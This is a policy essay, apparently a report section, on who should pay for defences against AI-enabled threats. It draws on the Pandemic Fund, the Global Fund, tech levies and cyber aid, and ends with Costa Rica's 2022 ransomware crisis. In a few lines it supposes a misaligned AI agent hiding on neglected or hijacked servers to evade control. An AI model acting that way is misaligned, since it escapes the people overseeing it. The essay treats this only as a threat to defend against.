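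A version for AI could treat computing power installed since 2022 like past emissions. The moral argument partly carries over. Club de Madrid's *Governing Global Public Goods* (2026) observes that the countries which contributed least to global crises bear most of the burden and have the least say in the institutions that handle them. But chips don't all do the same damage, as tonnes of carbon dioxide do. China's position might also be awkward, because it has relied on the climate principle as a developing country but would owe the second-largest amount based on computing power.

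Global Public Investment is a response to a different complaint, that donors make the decisions about aid while recipients wait. Collacott (2025), in *We Can Solve Global Challenges Through Global Public Investment*, sums up the alternative as "all benefit, all contribute, and all decide". Collacott directs the Global Public Investment Network, which campaigns for the idea. Every country would pay according to its means, as taxpayers do at home, and help decide how to spend the money. On the UN scale, Malawi would pay $90,000 and could argue for spending on hospitals when others wanted to secure banks.

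The strongest evidence for this approach comes from covid-19. Poorer countries asked to invest jointly with richer ones and share access to medicines, but rich countries promised them leftover vaccines instead. Collacott argues that this prolonged the pandemic and cost even the rich countries more.

Club de Madrid says that Global Public Investment is a framework and would not need one giant fund. Governments would open a budget line separate from aid and could add money from international levies. A country short of cash could count some domestic spending as its contribution, if that spending met agreed criteria. Malawi, for example, could meet its obligation by employing its own network staff. However, governments might relabel money they already planned to spend as contributions.

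Colombia, Chile and Norway's aid agency have backed the idea, and South Africa made it a priority when it led the G20's work on development in 2025. Collacott names none of the five largest contributors to the UN as supporters. They would lose the most influence under equal decision-making, since a country that paid $660 million would have to share control with one that paid $90,000. A poor country may also ask why it should pay anything towards a risk that others created.

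### Levies on technology companies

If AI companies create the risk, a fund could charge them directly and leave governments out of the formula. Relatively few companies would need to pay. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If charged in proportion to their computing power, they would owe $2.13 billion of the $3 billion. Guterres said the whole $3 billion was less than 1% of one major technology company's annual revenue (Patel, 2026, *UN chief urges $3bn AI fund, calls cost 'small price' for equity*). The five companies also rent their computers to other developers, which would probably bear part of the charge through higher prices.

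United Nations University (2026) describes two precedents. A levy on airline tickets helps fund Unitaid, which supports treatment for diseases in poorer countries. Companies that receive oil by sea pay into the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which compensate the victims of tanker spills. The oil funds are the closer parallel because a company contributes whether or not it had anything to do with a particular spill. Not having to trace the harm to one payer would be a great advantage with open-weight models. But these funds pay after an accident, and hardening has to be funded beforehand.

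A levy could also be charged on AI use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose "token taxes", surcharges on the small units of text that AI models process, collected at the point of sale. They want to replace tax revenue that governments may lose as AI takes over people's work. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that tax authorities could identify a single token, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A token tax would also miss criminals who run open-weight models on hijacked machines, but a clinic in Malawi that paid for an AI service would contribute.

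Other proposals would compete for the same money:

- Laurence Tubiana, a French former diplomat who helped design the Paris Agreement, wants taxes on AI and cryptocurrencies to pay for climate action, because both use so much energy (Rinnovabili's *Taxing AI and crypto could fund climate action, says Paris Agreement architect*).
- The American senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half the shares of certain AI companies for a national fund that would make annual payments to Americans, according to Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.
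- Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* favours a higher minimum tax on the most profitable companies worldwide, and concedes that this needs global coordination.

Each of these proposals would raise public money from AI's profits, but none would spend it mainly on other countries' cyber or disease defences. Climate Policy Initiative's *Solidarity Levies* (2026) notes that such a levy needs both legal authority to tax and agreed rules for passing the revenue on to developing countries. A finance minister who had just secured a new tax would have little reason to send the revenue abroad.

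Kenya's digital taxes show how little one country can collect alone. Kenya introduced a 1.5% tax on foreign digital services in 2021 and replaced it in December 2024 with an effective 3% levy on foreign providers' gross digital revenue. The taxes raised $12 million in the year to June, according to Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026). That is still more than ten times Kenya's share of a $3 billion fund divided on the UN scale, which would be about $1.1 million. But the United States has pressured other countries into withdrawing similar taxes, and it is pressing Kenya too. It is home to the companies that would pay most, and it is the main obstacle to an international levy.

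### The World Bank's payments for benefits abroad

The World Bank has put a version of the benefit principle into practice. Its Framework for Financial Incentives, which began operating in February 2025, rewards borrowers for projects that also help other countries. *Catalyzing Local Solutions to Global Challenges* (World Bank, 2025) gives infectious disease control as an example. The framework serves clients of the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank arm that lends mainly to middle-income countries. These borrowers can borrow more than usual, take longer to repay (up to 50 years in some cases), or receive a grant that lowers their interest payments.

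Suppose South Africa is considering a $50 million programme to secure its networks, which would be worth $40 million to South Africans and $30 million to people abroad. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but South Africa would lose $10 million if it had to repay a loan for the full amount. A $10 million grant from abroad would cover that loss and give people abroad protection worth $30 million. If the programme were worth $60 million to South Africans, a loan alone would be enough.

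Schwab recommends giving a country the smallest grant that would persuade it to act, and opposes paying it the full value of what foreigners gain. He concedes that working out this amount is the hardest part of applying the framework, because a government that hopes for a grant can exaggerate its reluctance. One remedy is an auction in which countries state the lowest grant they would accept and the money goes to the projects that offer the most benefit abroad per dollar.

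Schwab reports that shareholders' contributions allow about $2 billion a year in extra loans. Grants are much scarcer. The Livable Planet Fund, which pays for them, started with $200 million, aimed for $400 million by the end of 2025 and gave out $76 million in its first round. Cutting interest by one percentage point on $1 billion of loans costs $10 million a year, so $76 million would cover that cut for less than eight years.

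Several borrowers objected when shareholders settled the terms in 2024, as Center for Global Development's *Rancor and Reconciliation* recounts. China wanted poverty reduction to rank equally with global challenges and said that contributors should not be able to dictate how their money was used. The G24, a group of developing countries, made similar demands, as did a joint statement for South Africa, Nigeria and Angola. These countries worried that donors' priorities would replace their own. In April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the World Bank to drop its target of devoting 45% of lending to climate and return to its "core mission", and the Bank dropped the target in June (Down To Earth's *World Bank drops 45 per cent climate finance target*).

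The framework would suit outbreak detection better than cyber defence. Pandemic preparedness is one of the eight global challenges it covers, and preparedness clearly benefits people abroad. Digital technology is another, but Schwab groups it with goals that mostly benefit the country pursuing them. A government that wanted cheaper financing for network security would have to show which people abroad the spending would make safer.

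### Grants or loans for middle-income countries

Many of the most exposed systems are in middle-income countries such as South Africa, which has the largest share of Africa's known vulnerabilities. A fund that allocated money by exposure would therefore give much of it to states that can borrow at reasonable rates, and less to the poorest countries.

The World Bank is trustee for twelve climate-related funds that have raised over $48 billion, and more than four-fifths of the money is used in middle-income countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *The World Bank Should Ramp Up Finance for Climate*. Another publication from the Center argues that donors should increase support for the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest states, before putting more aid into subsidising emission cuts in middle-income countries. The argument is just as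 strong for AI-enabled threats if the money comes out of existing aid, because a grant to secure a bank in Johannesburg could mean one fewer disease laboratory in Malawi.

But a middle-income government will not willingly borrow to protect foreigners. Schwab's test is a reasonable way to choose between loans and grants case by case, because it is based on who gains from a project as well as on the country's income. Protection against ransomware mostly benefits the hospitals and companies that would otherwise lose their files, so a loan usually suffices. Clearing hijacked machines that attack other countries, or closing hiding places that a misaligned AI system could use, brings few benefits at home, so grants are easier to justify, even in Brazil or South Africa. The test matters less for low-income states, because they may be unable to repay a loan however much the project is worth to them.

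Middle-income countries could also both pay and receive money, as is intended under Global Public Investment. On the UN scale, Brazil would contribute about $42 million to a $3 billion fund and South Africa about $7.5 million, and either might receive more than it paid.

### Why giving remains voluntary

Despite these formulas, most money for shared international problems still comes from voluntary government contributions. During the covid-19 pandemic the ACT-Accelerator, a partnership to supply tests, treatments and vaccines, asked for $38.1 billion and received less than half. Free-riding explains part of the shortfall, and Club de Madrid also blames short political cycles and a narrow base of donors. It nonetheless lists voluntary funds that have achieved a lot, so governments are not simply indifferent.

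No authority can force a state to join a scheme, and states are careful not to create such an authority. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members asked the Secretary-General only for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*), which excluded compulsory dues. The resulting report covers bonds, debt forgiveness and contributions of digital assets, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

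Voluntary giving also leaves donors in control. A government can choose the country and the project, put its name on the result and stop after an election. It loses most of this control when it pays a fixed share into a common budget. Earmarking may irritate recipients and other contributors enough that they stay away. Club de Madrid reports that China has given earmarking as one of its reasons for not contributing to the Livable Planet Fund.

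Countries may not pay even the dues they have agreed to. The United States is the largest contributor to the UN budget and its largest defaulter, according to Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025). If it refused to join a $3 billion fund that used the UN scale, the other members would have to cover its $660 million share. Their bills would each rise by 28% (22 ÷ 78), to $769 million for China and $219 million for Germany. Some would probably leave too, which would raise the bills again for those that stayed.

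A formula can help even if it is voluntary. The UN Environment Programme publishes a suggested contribution for each member state and lets governments decide whether to pay it. The list shows voters and other donors which countries are giving less than their suggested share. Compulsory formulas can also work within a limited group. Richer states, for example, contribute to the Montreal Protocol's fund in line with the UN scale. With a suggested scale for AI-enabled threats, governments would at least not have to agree first on who is to blame.

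## Pooled funds against epidemics and how they share costs

Governments already share the cost of one kind of protection through voluntary contributions. The Pandemic Fund gives low- and middle-income countries grants for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to all the others. The G20, a group of large economies, asked for the fund after covid-19, and the World Bank has hosted it since 2022. Its rules and accounts show who contributes voluntarily and how long the money takes to reach a laboratory.

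### Who pays into the Pandemic Fund

By June 2026, 28 governments and foundations had pledged nearly $3 billion to the Pandemic Fund, according to a factsheet from the fund (2026). A pledge is only a statement of intent. The donor then signs an agreement with the World Bank, the fund's trustee, and often pays in instalments, so cash can lag far behind pledges. According to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025), donors had pledged $2.67 billion by 30 June 2025, signed agreements for $2.25 billion of it and paid $1.73 billion. The United States accounted for all of the unsigned $417 million, having pledged $1.117 billion and signed for $700 million, but it had still paid more than the next five donors together.

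The table compares what four countries had paid with what they would have owed if the fund had divided the same $1.73 billion according to the UN scale of assessments.

| Country | Paid by June 2025 | Share of all payments | Bill on the UN scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $700 million | 40.4% | $381 million |
| Germany | $176 million | 10.1% | $99 million |
| China | $50 million | 2.9% | $346 million |
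| India | $22 million | 1.3% | $19 million |

Germany's real contribution is larger, because it also helps to fund the European Commission, which paid $248 million. China paid about a seventh of its notional bill, while India paid slightly more than its own and also receives grants. *Strengthening Our Defenses Against Global Health Threats* (Basu, 2026) describes an Indian project that is modernising laboratories and linking them across 12 states. Three foundations gave about $36 million in total, and the trustee's list of donors includes no technology company.

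### How donors and recipients share the votes

The Pandemic Fund's *Governing Board* page lists 21 voting members. Donor governments have nine votes, governments eligible for grants have nine, civil society organisations have two and foundations have one, so neither donors nor recipients have a majority alone. The United States, the European Commission, Germany and Italy each have their own vote, and the other donor governments share five. China and Saudi Arabia, which had paid $70 million between them by mid-2025, share one vote, the same as the United States with its $700 million.

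The Pandemic Fund's founders first planned a board that gave donors more weight. In *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right*, Transparency International Global Health reports that they gave recipients as many seats as donors after critics objected, but considers two votes too few for civil society. This arrangement resembles the "all decide" part of Global Public Investment. The United States has kept its seat on these terms, which weakens the argument that large contributors will never share control with small ones.

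### How a country gets a grant

Countries competed for grants from the Pandemic Fund over three rounds. In the first, applicants submitted 179 proposals worth $2.56 billion, and the board approved 19 of them for $338 million, according to the fund's first progress report. Over the three rounds, applicants asked for more than six times the money available. Competition is a poor way to find the countries with the worst surveillance, because it rewards ministries that can write a good proposal, and those countries often have no staff free to write one.

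The fourth round, which opened in April 2026 as a pilot, tries to correct this. Under the Pandemic Fund's *Guidance Note For Applicants of the Fourth Call to Proposals* (2026), only 15 countries may apply. The fund chose them for their high risk and weak capacity, and none had won a grant of its own before. They include Afghanistan, Haiti, Mali, Nigeria and Sudan, where fighters seized the national laboratory in 2023. The fund set a grant ceiling for each country in advance, based on the country's needs, population, income and working conditions. It tells each government its ceiling privately, so outsiders cannot check whether the neediest countries got the most.

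A government has until 31 March 2027 to apply to the Pandemic Fund. It chooses at least one of 14 approved agencies, such as UNICEF or the World Bank, and plans a three-year project in surveillance, laboratories or staffing. Officials from the ministries of finance and health must sign. The secretariat checks the papers, then a technical panel marks the application in five sections. Under the fund's *Scoring and Weighting Methodology* (2026), these include the project's scope and costs, the country's needs and its co-financing. An application needs at least 80% in every section. A country that fails gets detailed comments and may try twice more. The board makes the final decision, and the trustee sends the money to the agency, which passes it on.

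The agency may charge a fee of up to 7% of the grant, or 10% in exceptional cases such as countries in conflict. By mid-2025 the board had approved $59 million in such fees and $40 million for the fund's own administration. The fund advertises operating costs of 0.45% of cumulative contributions, but the $40 million alone was 2.3% of the cash received, possibly because the advertised figure covers a single year.

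WHO was the main agency in the early rounds, with 48% of the project money approved by mid-2025, but it is not among the 14 agencies listed for the fourth round. The guidance gives no specific reason, but only agencies with a signed financial agreement may take part. The other agencies will have to work without WHO in some of the world's hardest places.

### How the fund counts the money it mobilises

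A Pandemic Fund grant covers only part of a project. The fund aims for every $1 it gives to attract $5 from outside lenders and donors and $4 from the recipient's own budget. At those ratios, a $10 million grant would support a $100 million project. The targets apply to the fund's whole portfolio, and countries in debt distress or at high risk of it need not meet the $4 target. The fund calls the outside money "co-financing" and the recipient's share "co-investment", though both are co-financing in the ordinary sense.

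On this basis the fund reports that $1.4 billion in grants has "unlocked" $10.1 billion, with $6.1 billion from international partners and $4 billion from recipients' budgets. It describes the total, including its own grants, as an $11.5 billion portfolio, about 12% of which is its own money. The $10.1 billion is a poor measure of the new money the grants have produced.

Much of this money is still only promised. Basu, who runs the fund, writes that by mid-2025 partners had paid out 45% of the international money promised in the first two rounds, and recipients 21.5% of the domestic money. The third round accounts for $2.5 billion of the international total and $1.56 billion of the domestic one, according to a brief from the Pandemic Fund (2026). That leaves about $6 billion promised in the first two rounds, of which roughly $2.1 billion had been paid out. Some delay is normal, since most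 of the first projects were only halfway through. But signatories rate the certainty of payment as high, moderate or low on the fund's form for these promises, and the headline total does not distinguish between the ratings.

Some co-financing would have arrived anyway. Suppose the World Bank was about to lend a country $40 million for clinics, and the government lists that loan as co-financing when it applies for a $10 million grant. The fund can report that it mobilised $40 million, although the grant added only its own $10 million. The fourth-round rules try to prevent this by counting only additional money, and they exclude existing salaries and running costs unless the government has redirected them to the project. In the first round, co-financing only had to "seek to" bring in new money "over time". Even the stricter rules accept a loan that a bank has moved out of another programme,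 so the country may have lost something else, such as a maternity ward, to fund the project.

Most of the international money comes from development banks, which mainly lend, and this causes a further distortion. A $50 million loan counts in full, although the country has to repay it. Even if the loan were interest-free and due in ten years, it would be worth only as much as a grant of about $20 million, assuming money could otherwise earn 5%. Contributions in kind are also hard to value, because a ministry can set its own price on the land, buildings or staff time it offers.

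Other funds have these problems too. The Independent Evaluation Office of the Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects, wrote that co-financing "remains mostly a black box". It noted that little is known about whether the promised money arrives and questioned the credibility of in-kind contributions. It also cited research suggesting that high co-financing ratios can lead a fund to choose projects that achieve less per dollar of total spending. Funds count different things as co-financing. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that Gavi counts the share of vaccine costs that countries pay, while the Global Fund counts domestic funding for the wider health sector. A government could probably report some of the same spending to both the Global Fund and the Pandemic Fund.

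If half of the $10.1 billion would have gone to the same work anyway, each grant dollar attracted about $3.60, not $7.20. Finding the true ratio would require establishing what governments and banks would have spent without the grants.

### What has been paid out, and with what results

By late 2026 the board had awarded $1.4 billion in three rounds, but it awards money long before anyone can spend it. As of 30 June 2025, the trustee had sent agencies $225 million for projects, 27% of the $826 million the board had approved for them. The trust fund held $1.6 billion, of which $975 million was uncommitted. Its investments had earned $169 million since the start, three-quarters as much as the trustee had sent out for projects. The fund supports three-year projects and has to hold the money before it approves them, so some balance is unavoidable. Still, the uncommitted sum was nearly three times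 the total awarded in the first round, when applicants had asked for more than seven times what they got.

Most of the evidence on results comes from the fund itself. The Pandemic Fund's second progress report (2026) lists over 350 new or improved laboratories and more than 140,000 trained health workers, nearly 90,000 of them community health workers. These figures show what the money bought, but not how well countries now handle outbreaks. Basu gives a measure closer to an outcome, reporting that the share of supported countries meeting the 7-1-7 target for detecting, reporting and responding to outbreaks rose from 14% to 52%. In Mongolia, the authorities detected an anthrax outbreak in two days and began their response within four.

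There is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the fund, and countries were rebuilding their surveillance after covid-19 anyway. Basu's example of Rwanda's Marburg outbreak is also weaker than it looks. Rwanda reported that 22.7% of patients died, which Basu compares with a historical average of over 85%, but that average is usually estimated at about 50%. Good hospital care also affects survival.

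Independent reviews have not settled whether the Pandemic Fund's grants work. The fund's first review finished in October 2023, three months after the first awards, so it could assess only how the fund chose projects. PreventionWeb's *Ahead of the crisis* summarises an independent evaluation of the World Bank Group's wider work on epidemics, covering more than $20 billion in 145 countries from 1991 to 2024. The evaluators found progress in laboratories, surveillance and staffing, but poor integration of work on human and animal health. These findings support the general approach but provide little evidence about the Pandemic Fund's grants.

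### Money for an emergency

On 17 May 2026, WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there is no vaccine or treatment. The Pandemic Fund's board then released up to $220.6 million, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). About 80% of it, $175.7 million, came from projects already under way in countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo and Kenya. The remaining $44.9 million was for projects in Uganda, the Central African Republic and the Republic of Congo that the fund approved faster than usual.

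Redirecting money is quick, and a laboratory project in an affected country may well be the right place to take it from. But this uses money meant for detecting the next outbreak to respond to the current one. If a country has $20 million for surveillance and moves $8 million of it to its Ebola response, it has $12 million left unless a donor replaces the $8 million.

Gavi's First Response Fund, by contrast, has money ready before an emergency, so Gavi can order vaccines at once instead of appealing to donors first. During covid-19, richer countries had ordered first and low-income ones had to wait. Gavi set up the fund in 2024 with up to $500 million, and its first test was mpox. WHO declared an emergency on 14 August 2024, and on 18 September Gavi announced that it would buy 500,000 doses. Making and delivering doses still takes time, and there was no vaccine to buy against Bundibugyo.

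### The Global Fund's smaller replenishment

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is older and much larger than the Pandemic Fund, and it asks donors to replenish it every three years. The eighth replenishment raised $12.64 billion, the Global Fund (2026) announced in February 2026. The target was $18 billion, which the fund estimated would prevent roughly 400 million infections between 2027 and 2029. The table, based on Health Policy Watch, Aidspan and Donor Tracker, which follow health aid, shows how some large donors' pledges changed.

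| Donor | Eighth replenishment | Compared with the seventh |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.6 billion | Down 23%, from $6 billion |
| Germany | €1 billion | Down €200 million |
| United Kingdom | £850 million | Lower |
| France | About €670 million, not final in early 2026 | Down 58%, from €1.6 billion |
| European Commission | €700 million planned over four years, delayed | Down about 26% a year |
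| Spain | €145 million | Up more than 11% |

France told the pledging summit in November 2025 that its support was unchanged, according to the Global Fund (2025). Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* (2026) reports that France then cut its contribution to reduce its budget deficit. The European Commission missed the summit because the replenishment period spans two of the EU's long-term budgets. Aidspan and Donor Tracker describe similar pressure in Britain, which has lowered its overall aid target from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income.

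Other donors could not make up the difference. Companies and foundations gave a record $1.34 billion, but the American reduction alone was $1.4 billion. South Africa's government more than doubled its pledge, to $26.6 million, while Nigeria pledged $15 million and Uganda $3 million. Together these pledges were about 0.35% of the total. African governments contribute far more by paying for their own health services, which the Global Fund requires as co-financing. Before the 2023–2025 grants, Aidspan complained that the fund published no data on how much of this money governments actually spent.

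The Global Fund collects much of what donors pledge, but slowly. By 31 March 2026 it had received $11.9 billion from its seventh replenishment, or 86% of adjusted pledges, and $921 million from its eighth, or 8%, according to a Global Fund (2026) board paper.

With less to spend, the board allocated $10.78 billion to countries for 2027 to 2029, concentrated on the poorest countries with the most disease (allAfrica, 2026). Middle-income countries must move faster towards paying for themselves. This is a defensible way to ration aid for AIDS and malaria. It would work less well for protection against attackers, who may find more to exploit in a middle-income country that has just lost its grant than in a poorer one with few computers.

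### Pathogen samples in exchange for vaccines

Richer countries need the early access to new pathogens that poorer countries can provide, but a country that shares a sample may get nothing in return. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO members agreed on an exchange for influenza viruses in 2011, and the Pandemic Agreement they adopted in May 2025 would extend it to other pathogens with pandemic potential.

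Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples and sequences through a common system. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests, donating at least half of that share and selling the rest at affordable prices. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), published by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, quotes the clause. If a company made 100 million doses, WHO could distribute 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. Africa alone has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so 20% would not cover every poor country in proportion to its population, but it would be a large improvement on waiting for leftovers.

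The system cannot start, and the agreement cannot open for signature, until governments finish an annex on how the system would work. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries, reports that in September negotiators still had not agreed on which pathogens the system covers, what a country must do when it detects one, which laboratories and databases may take part, or how the advisory group would report.

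Delegates reported significant progress on legally binding benefit-sharing at the ninth round of talks, which ended on 13 November, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that they plan three more rounds between January and March 2027 and now aim to finish by the World Health Assembly in May. The United States left WHO in January 2026. US companies might still sign contracts to supply WHO, but negotiators have not yet defined "participating manufacturer".

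### The UN declaration on pandemics

Governments hoped to adopt a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness by consensus on 25 September 2026 but failed. The General Assembly passed it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). The American delegation objected to the declaration's language on reproductive health, its repeated use of "equity" and its references to agreements that the United States has not joined.

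The declaration puts the gap in preparedness funding at $15 billion a year and describes existing funding as fragmented, too small and too dependent on development aid. The Pandemic Fund has awarded about half a billion dollars a year since its first grants, or roughly 3% of that gap. An alliance of civil society groups welcomed the vote but found few concrete or time-bound commitments in the text. The remark about development aid could matter more in the long run. If governments came to see preparedness as their own protection, they could pay for it from health or security budgets, and it would not compete for aid money with schools in Malawi.

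### Applying the model to AI-enabled threats

A fund for defence against AI-enabled threats would probably depend on the same few governments that finance epidemic funds. The United States had provided 40% of the Pandemic Fund's cash by mid-2025 and 36% of the Global Fund's latest pledges. It also hosts most of the world's AI computing power, which gives it reason to pay but also to resist outside rules.

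It makes more sense to accept the largest donor's money and spend it on things that need no renewal, such as replacing obsolete servers, than to limit that donor's share. Donors who give steadily could then pay for salaries and monitoring, which stop when the money does. Under the UN's 22% ceiling, the Pandemic Fund could have accepted only $291 million from the United States alongside the other donors' $1.03 billion. It would have had $1.32 billion instead of $1.73 billion, and an American withdrawal would still have left it with $1.03 billion.

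The Pandemic Fund's co-financing targets would also deter some of the most useful projects. Suppose clearing hijacked machines in Brazil would cost $10 million and bring $2 million in benefits to Brazil and $8 million to other countries. At the fund's ratios, the grant would be $1 million, outside lenders would provide $5 million and Brazil would pay $4 million. Brazil would pay more than it gained and would also have loans to repay, so it would refuse. Co-financing suits projects that mainly protect the recipient, such as hospital backups. When most of the benefit goes abroad, the grant should cover most of the cost.

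Speed matters even more against AI-enabled threats than in health. The Pandemic Fund took ten months from its founding to its first awards, and nearly two years later it had paid out about a quarter of the project money it had approved. That is slow when criminals already automate their attacks and protection against misaligned AI has a deadline. A cyber fund could copy Gavi's reserve, but a ministry under attack cannot recruit specialists quickly, even with cash. The fund would also need security firms already under contract and permitted by each government to enter its networks.

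Equal voting between donors and recipients would probably work less smoothly for AI-enabled threats than it does for epidemics. A new clinic protects nearby patients and helps detect outbreaks that could spread elsewhere, so donors and recipients can support it for different reasons. In computer security, a recipient may want to protect its tax office, while donors care more about neglected servers where an AI agent could hide. A fund could keep two budgets. Donors and recipients would jointly control the larger one, and donors would pay the full cost of a smaller one for protection that mainly benefits them.

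The exchange of samples for vaccines could be easier to adapt to cyberattacks. Governments could share malicious software and records of intrusions, and receive detection tools and early warning of flaws in return. The vaccine talks are hard partly because doses are scarce in a pandemic, whereas security tools cost almost nothing to copy, so rich countries could share them without running short. They would be more reluctant to share details of unrepaired flaws, which could leak to attackers or help a government that wants to spy on its own people.

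## Foreign aid for cyber defence and its results

Cyber defence has no equivalent of the Pandemic Fund. Governments pay for one another's network security through many small programmes with separate rules, and few publish evidence of their results. One of the fullest records comes from Costa Rica, which received foreign help before, during and after a national emergency in 2022.

### What the aid buys

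Many programmes start with a national incident response team, a small office that other organisations contact when someone breaks into their systems. The first warning often comes from abroad. The team finds the owner of the affected machine, helps to disconnect it, works out how the intruder got in, and tells other organisations what to look for. The last step is the most likely to benefit other countries, because a description of an attack on one ministry can help a foreign bank recognise the same attack.

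Donors also help to draft laws. A cybercrime law defines offences and lets the police demand records from telephone and internet companies, while a reporting law requires institutions to disclose break-ins. Donors provide courses for technicians and police, and exercises in which officials rehearse a crisis. Support for monitoring includes security operations centres, where staff follow the activity of many institutions at once, and software that checks each computer for suspicious behaviour. In an emergency, a donor may lend specialists or give equipment and software.

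Security tools achieve little without enough staff to run them. Albania's government had to shut down its systems in July 2022 after attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint file-sharing software. Atlantic Council's *The impact of corruption on cybersecurity* notes that Microsoft had released a fix two years earlier. The fix was free, but the understaffed IT teams had not installed it.

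### The channels

| Channel | Backers | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral programmes | Individual governments and the EU | Equipment, training, legal advice and emergency help |
| World Bank Cybersecurity Multi-Donor Trust Fund | Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands at its launch in 2021 | Studies and advice for governments |
| Global Forum on Cyber Expertise | Member governments, companies and other organisations | Introductions between donors and recipients, and a public database of projects |
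| Common Good Cyber Fund | G7 leaders, with the first money from Britain and Canada | Grants to non-profit organisations |
| UN Global Mechanism | All UN members | Talks on needs and principles |

Bilateral programmes supply the fastest help and most of the equipment. After ransomware froze almost all of the government's servers in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state, in 2022, Australia helped rebuild the network, according to Lawfare. A government that already has such a partner can expect help within days, while one without has to look for a partner during the attack.

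The World Bank's trust fund pays mainly for planning and analysis. According to eTrade for all, it helps governments plan strategically and base their policies on data. Ordinary World Bank loans pay for servers and software, with security as one component of a larger digital project. The World Bank's *Building cyber resilience at national scale* argues that governments should design security into digital projects from the start, which is cheaper than adding it later and lets a borrower pay for protection without a separate loan.

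The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, founded in The Hague in 2015, is mostly a meeting place. It can tell a donor that another country is already training the same police force, but it cannot make either country stop. In July 2025, UN members agreed to set up the Global Mechanism, a permanent body to replace a series of temporary working groups on cyber security. It has even less to spend than the Forum. One of its two specialised groups deals with capacity-building, meaning aid that should leave recipients able to do the work themselves. Poorer states also wanted a UN fund, but members put off that decision.

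The Common Good Cyber Fund pays non-profit organisations, not governments. These organisations look after shared parts of the internet, such as security tools and the systems that direct traffic, or protect people at high risk, such as journalists. Bosco, Daniel and Reitinger make the case for the fund in *Closing the cyber equity gap*, citing a World Economic Forum survey in which 37% of non-governmental organisations and 23% of public bodies called their own cyber resilience inadequate, compared with 11% of private firms. Reitinger chairs the fund's advisory committee, so the article is partly an appeal for money. The reasoning is still sound for shared tools, because a free scanner that finds exposed servers works in every country and no single government has much reason to pay for it.

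### The American retreat

Until 2025 the United States was one of the main sources of cyber aid. In January of that year President Trump froze most foreign aid, and by July his administration had closed USAID, the main American aid agency, which had run cyber projects in Ukraine and the Balkans. The State Department also dismissed staff from its cyber bureau that month. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends American civilian networks and shares warnings with foreign response teams, lost about a third of its workforce during the year. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise.

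The total loss is hard to calculate because aid statistics usually record cyber projects under communications, policing or public administration. The loss of staff may matter more than the loss of money. NZ Herald reported that when Costa Rica came under attack in 2022, CISA could help at once because the two countries' response teams already knew each other. A new donor can replace a grant within a budget year, but officials need much longer to build that trust. The channels in the table cannot fill the gap soon because most give advice or introductions.

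### Costa Rica's crisis

Costa Rica had taken formal steps to prepare for cyberattacks. It created a response team in 2012 and adopted a national strategy in 2017 with help from the Organization of American States (OAS). The science and technology ministry, MICITT, ran both. Between 2019 and 2021, officials held two cyberattack exercises with foreign support.

*Ley de Ciberseguridad de Costa Rica* (Hernandez Rojas, 2022), a bill to create a national cyber agency, cites a 2021 audit which found that 62% of Costa Rica's public institutions had nobody dedicated to cybersecurity. The World's *Son of Conti* (2022) reported that fewer than five people handled security controls for more than 300 institutions. Yet public bodies had budgeted about 1.3 trillion colones, roughly $2 billion, for information technology between 2017 and 2021.

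On Easter Sunday, 17 April 2022, an international monitor warned Jorge Mora, the official in charge of Costa Rica's digital governance, of an intrusion at the finance ministry. Mora later learned that ministry staff had noticed it two days earlier and thought they could deal with it themselves. Conti, a Russian criminal group, had used compromised login details to install malware on one machine, and it spread from there. Americas Quarterly's *The Dramatic Cyberattack That Put Latin America on Alert* tells the story largely from Mora's side. The government could hardly make payments or collect taxes, and customs officers went back to paper. Conti demanded $10 million, and President Carlos Alvarado, who had three weeks left in office, refused.

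Conti then attacked one institution after another for a week. Mora's team of five slept in shifts, and the government had no budget left. Spain, the United States, Israel, Cisco and Microsoft lent staff and donated systems. They could act quickly because cooperation agreements were already in place, and Mora also credits the two rehearsals. By the second week, his team was detecting break-ins early enough to contain some of the damage.

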